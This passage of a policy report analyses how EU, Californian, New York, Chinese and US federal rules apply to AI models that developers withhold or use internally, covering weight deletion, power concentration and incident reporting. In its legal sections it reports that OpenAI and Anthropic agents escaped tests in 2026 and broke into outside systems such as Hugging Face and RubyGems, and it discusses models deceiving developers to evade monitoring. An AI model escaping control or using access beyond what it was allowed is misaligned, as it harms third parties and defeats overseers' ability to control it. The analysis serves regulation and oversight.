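It may then make sense to delete the weights. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* objected that if a company stops only when a model has reached the critical level, it already has a model that is dangerous even to keep. The post also raised the possibility of reverting to an earlier version. This would preserve much of the work, but the company would also have to delete every backup of the dangerous version. But deletion destroys evidence that investigators may need after an incident, and a company that still has the training data and methods can build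 the model again. If the company expects to need the weights later, it could encrypt them and divide the key among several people, so that no single employee could restore the model.

### The concentration of power

A company that withholds a model but doesn't delete it has something that others lack. Zuckerberg argues for open models partly because he worries about this advantage, and Apollo Research's scenario of a small group accumulating power unseen starts with a model that only insiders can use.

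The worry is small for a model in encrypted storage, but much greater if the company uses the model to write its software, find flaws in other firms' products or build the next model, because these advantages accumulate. OpenAI showed how much a developer can do with its own systems when it set 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and solved it.

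That case also suggests that publishing weights would only partly restore the balance. Few universities could afford to run 10,000 agents even if they had the weights, so the company with the most computers would still gain the most. Publication would also help by making users independent. A company that only hosts a model can raise the price or close an account, and a government can order it to cut people off. Nobody can do that to a hospital that runs its own copy. Hosting therefore answers the objection better than keeping the model for staff, but less well than publishing the weights.

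A company that considers a model too dangerous for outsiders to use could also limit its own advantage from it. It could let staff use the model only for testing, safety research and fixing security flaws, not for products or for training a successor. Its executives would then have less to gain from exaggerating the danger. No major developer appears to have such a rule. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research on more capable ones is a small step in that direction, but the wait ends even if no one else has access to the model.

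Under such a rule, the company would learn less about how the model behaves in ordinary work, and competitors without the rule could pull ahead. A much lighter requirement would be for the company to tell an outside body, within a fixed number of days, that a withheld model exists, what it can do and what staff may use it for. This would not share the model's benefits, but it would make it harder for a few people to use the model in secret. If only a government were told, it might want to use the model itself, since an intelligence agency could use unknown software flaws found by the model for spying. The company should therefore also inform someone independent of the government, such as an outside assessor with the right to publish.

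## Legal duties triggered by training and by release

Whether a company must tell any authority about a model it withholds depends on what triggers the legal duty. Some duties begin when a company trains a large enough model, and others when it lets outsiders use one. Developers base their own thresholds on what a model can do, but most of these laws base theirs on the amount of computing used in training. That amount is a rough guide to danger, but a company knows it before training starts, while dangerous abilities may only show up in tests months later.

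Suppose an American company earns more than $500 million a year and has offices in California, New York and Dublin. It plans to train a language model with 2 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, roughly enough to train 500 billion parameters on 67 trillion words and word fragments. Only its own staff use the model for a year, and then the company publishes the weights.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets special duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", those that could cause serious harm across the EU. A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities". Under *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The imaginary model takes 20 times as many. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model that is equally capable, such as one that a company trained cheaply on a larger model's answers.

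The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the limit or learning that it will. The company may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the classification stands unless the Commission agrees. The Commission publishes a list of models classified as posing systemic risk, though it must respect trade secrets.

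According to the Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*), lawmakers set such an early deadline because companies plan large training runs and reserve the computers well in advance. They considered early notice especially important for planned open-source releases, since it is harder to make a company comply after publication. The argument from irreversibility therefore led lawmakers to require earlier notice rather than limit release more strictly.

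A provider of a systemic-risk model must test it, reduce the risks from its development, release and use, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. Most of the Act depends on "placing on the market", which means making a model available in the EU for the first time as part of a business, paid or free. Offering access through an API and offering the weights for download both count, so the Act treats hosted and open-weight release largely alike.

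Under the Act's open-source exemption, a developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and instructions under a free licence does not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, as Constantin noted when Meta was deciding whether to publish Muse Spark 1.3. Publishing a model gives people much of the information that the documentation would contain, but it does not make a dangerous model safer.

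### What the Code of Practice requires before release

A Code of Practice from July 2025 details how companies can meet these duties. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it had to show another way that it complied with the Act.

A signatory must have a safety framework in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission. According to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, an Apollo Research memorandum (Pistillo, 2025), it may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. This condition is the closest thing to a legal development threshold among the rules now in force. But signing is voluntary, and each signatory defines what risk is acceptable.

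METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, illustrates how a signatory could set different conditions for development and release. One tier covers models that can carry out damaging cyberattacks autonomously, at no greater cost than human experts. Before developing such a model, the company would need security at RAND's SL3. Before giving outsiders access to the model's advanced hacking abilities, it would also have to verify its customers' identities. The hypothetical company in the template runs quick tests each time a training run's effective compute doubles. For the model in this section, that would mean about four rounds of tests between the EU limit and the end of training.

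Signatories must protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. However, the Code exempts any model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This exemption has the same weakness as DeepSeek's L1 tier, because the theft of a weaker model can still matter.

Before releasing a model, a signatory must also send a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must explain how the company has used the model, including in developing other models. This duty doesn't arise if the company never releases the model, so the AI Office might not receive the report for a model that is used only internally to build successors.

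### Whether the Act covers testing inside a company

The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service, according to the copy of Article 2 published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market, according to the annotated text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A company that never releases a model can therefore argue that the Act never covered that model.

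This became a practical dispute after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests in 2026 and broke into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

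The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that it believes a provider's duties run from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. This would explain why the Act requires notice before a model is finished. The Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, treat everything a provider later develops from the same training run as part of the same model. So if the imaginary company sells one version of its model and keeps a more dangerous one for its staff, the Commission can treat both as one model that is already on the market.

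Some lawyers object that the testing exemption has no such limit. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around placing products on the market, and that there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

The Act does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", which it defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The agents reached Hugging Face's real servers, but OpenAI never intended them to leave the test environment, so this exception probably doesn't settle whether the exemption applies.

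Pistillo offers another way to bring withheld models under the Act. A company puts an AI system, meaning a model together with the software that makes it usable, into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU. If the imaginary company's staff in Dublin use the model as an assistant, the company has arguably put a system into service, even if it has no customers. The argument is weaker for the model by itself, because the Act mentions own use only for AI systems. But the Act's preamble states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". A preamble helps judges interpret a law, but it cannot create duties by itself.

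This reading would cover many withheld models but perhaps not the incidents that started the dispute. Apollo Research explains that it still leaves training and experiments before any deployment outside the Act. The agents escaped during tests, so they might not have been in service. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house falls outside the Act, and notes that an internal-only research model played the largest confirmed part in the Hugging Face break-in.

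The Commission has a fairly strong case if the escaped model shares its main training run with a model on the market, but a much weaker case if it is a prototype that came from a separate run and that the company never planned to release. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that companies may not have to report future ones. According to Soares, the Commission has already acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an escape in May, in which its models interacted with RubyGems, a site for sharing software. The Commission therefore seems to think that the Act covers at least some escapes during testing.

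If the Commission wins, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had this power since August 2, 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can also demand access to a model for testing and restrict or withdraw it from the EU market, but withdrawal achieves nothing if the model was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could require a company to restrict its models' internet access until it has fixed the safety problems. That would be much more useful for models in testing.

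### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model it intends to take past this threshold. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

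The imaginary company's first duties therefore begin on the first day of training. Because its revenue exceeds $500 million, it also counts as a "large" frontier developer and must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's danger thresholds, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it reviews risks before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally". The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public cannot request these summaries under the state's public records law.

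Other duties begin with deployment, which California defines as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. Access mainly for testing or developing the model does not count. The company could therefore give METR access for an evaluation without deploying the model, but giving a hospital access for its daily work would count as deployment. Before or when it deploys the model, the company must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. As in the EU, publishing the weights and opening an API trigger the same duty.

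California is stricter than DeepSeek about marginal risk in one respect. A company may disregard a risk from information only if the information is already public in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. If a competitor's open-weight model already gives instructions for making a nerve agent, the imaginary company must still count the risk that its own model will do so.

The rules on reporting incidents are much weaker. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of weights and loss of control qualify only if they result in death or bodily injury. If a spy copied the imaginary model and nobody was hurt, this law would not require the company to report the theft. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify, but only if this happens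 outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under these definitions, even the Hugging Face break-in might not have been reportable.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the same definitions of deployment and critical safety incident. As in California, a large developer that trains a model above the threshold must publish a framework and provide summaries of internal risk, and must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys the model.

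New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, counted from when they have good reason to believe one has happened. Their internal-risk summaries are due every three months unless a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services agrees to another schedule. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while California's maximum is $1 million for any violation.

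New York also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement must mostly give the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts. The office may ask for more information, but the Act does not make permission depend on how dangerous a model is.

The version New York's legislature passed in 2025 had such a test. It would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which amounts to a legal release threshold. It would not have barred the company from developing the model, so it would have created a gap like the one in Meta's original framework. The final Act has no such ban. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that it also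 dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections.

Another deletion matters even more for withheld models. An earlier bill on the New York State Senate's website counted the theft, accidental release or escape of a model's weights as a safety incident if it provided clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been injured.

### China's rules for public services

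China regulates generative AI mainly when companies offer it to the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, cover services that produce text, images, audio or video for people in mainland China. They exclude companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

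A provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities before launching a service that could influence public opinion. The measures also require lawful training data, so a company that plans a public service has to consider them during training. The measures impose no duties on a company that keeps its model for research, however capable the model is.

It is less clear how the measures apply to a company that only publishes weights. They define a provider as someone who offers a generative AI service, including through an API, and do not mention downloads. Anyone who builds a public chatbot with downloaded weights is clearly a provider. DeepSeek is covered as a host because it runs its own app and API, but its separate approval for open weights goes beyond what the measures clearly require. The measures deal mostly with illegal content, discrimination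 and privacy. Using a model internally to find software flaws or design its successor is outside both their scope and their main concerns.

### Two rules that never took full effect

California came close to regulating training much more strictly. SB 1047, which its legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft, and the ability to shut the model down completely. In its final form, the bill required the shutdown ability only for copies under the developer's control.

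SB 1047 also had a danger threshold, which applied to internal use as well as release. It would have barred a developer from making a model available to others, or using it for anything beyond training, testing or legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. A company could therefore have trained and tested such a model, but not let its engineers use it for their ordinary work. This would have removed much of companies' ability to profit from models they consider too dangerous for everyone else.

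Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. The objection about size is reasonable and also applies to SB 53, but a badly set threshold does less damage there because SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose information.

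Unlike most safety frameworks, the Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule issued in January 2025, was less strict on published weights than on closed ones. It required a licence to send the weights of closed models abroad if their training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies based in the US and 18 allies. It exempted published weights. The imaginary company would have needed a licence to sell a copy of its withheld model to a firm in India, but not to publish the weights worldwide.

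This was partly because US export law generally does not cover published information. Officials also judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks at the time, and few if any open-weight models were then large enough to reach the limit. They also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open-weight one, since a foreign buyer could download something better. But the simplest way for a company to avoid the licence would have been to publish its weights, which would also have spread them furthest. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

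### The White House accord

The federal government has since relied on voluntary commitments. According to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

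These commitments apply to the companies whether or not they release a particular model, so they could be useful for withheld models if auditors are allowed to examine those models. An auditor who sees only released models would add little to what transparency reports provide.

### The imaginary model under each set of rules

The table assumes that the company has signed the EU's Code of Practice and the White House accord.

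| Rules | While only staff use the model | When the company publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice to the Commission before or early in training, at least if the company plans to release the model; the other duties are in dispute | All duties for models with systemic risk, with no open-source exemption |
| EU Code of Practice | A safety framework, tests during training and protection of the weights; work continues only if the company judges the risk acceptable | A report to the AI Office before release; the duty to protect the weights ends |
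| California's SB 53 | A published framework, regular summaries of internal risk, reports of critical incidents | A transparency report |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same as in California, plus a disclosure statement | A transparency report |
| China's 2023 measures | No duties | Unclear for publication alone; an assessment and registration for many public services that use the model |
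| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A safety protocol, security and a way to shut the model down before training; no ordinary staff use if the risk is unreasonable | No release if the risk is unreasonable |
| US export rule (rescinded) | A licence to send the weights abroad, with exceptions for US and allied companies | No licence |
| White House accord (voluntary) | A safety team and an outside auditor | No separate condition reported |

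### How far the law follows the companies' thresholds

None of the laws in force sets a level of danger above which a company may not publish a model's weights, or a higher level above which it may not keep developing the model. California, New York and the EU's Code leave companies to choose their own thresholds. But the two states can fine a large developer for not following its own framework. In California, the attorney general can sue if a company releases a model that its published framework bars it from releasing.

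The companies can still change those rules. In both states, a developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. If Meta had removed an unconditional ban on releasing high-tier models, it could have complied with SB 53 simply by explaining why. The threat of a fine may also make companies prefer vague commitments, since it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to reduce risk to "acceptable" levels. A maximum penalty of $1 million is small compared with the cost of a delayed training run, although a public lawsuit might worry a company more than the fine.

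It is also unclear which documents are enforceable. OpenAI's commitment to halt development of Critical models is in its Preparedness Framework, while its newer Frontier Governance Framework explains how it complies with Californian and European law. A court might have to decide whether SB 53 makes that commitment binding.

The laws also mainly distinguish internal use from any use by outsiders, whereas most companies distinguish hosting a model from publishing its weights. OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, for example, often allow hosted release of models whose weights they would not publish. If the imaginary company opens an API in June and publishes the weights of the same model in December, neither American state clearly requires a second transparency report for the unmodified model, even though the company cannot reverse the publication. Lawmakers could easily fix this by requiring a new risk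 assessment before a company publishes the weights of a model it already hosts.

A withheld model is subject to the fewest legal duties when its developer has little revenue. A start-up may raise billions of dollars and train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations while selling almost nothing. In California and New York, it would have to report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would not need a safety framework or have to send summaries of internal risk. If it never released the model, it would not need a transparency report either. In the EU, it could argue that the model was only for research. SB 1047 would have covered the start-up because its threshold was based on training cost instead of company revenue.

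The other serious omission is theft that has not yet hurt anyone. The EU's Code requires signatories to report the theft of weights as a serious incident, but the American state laws require a report only after the theft leads to an injury. By then, investigators may have lost their best chance to find the thief, and defenders will have had no warning that someone else has the model. New York's earlier bill had a better rule, which restricted neither research nor release.
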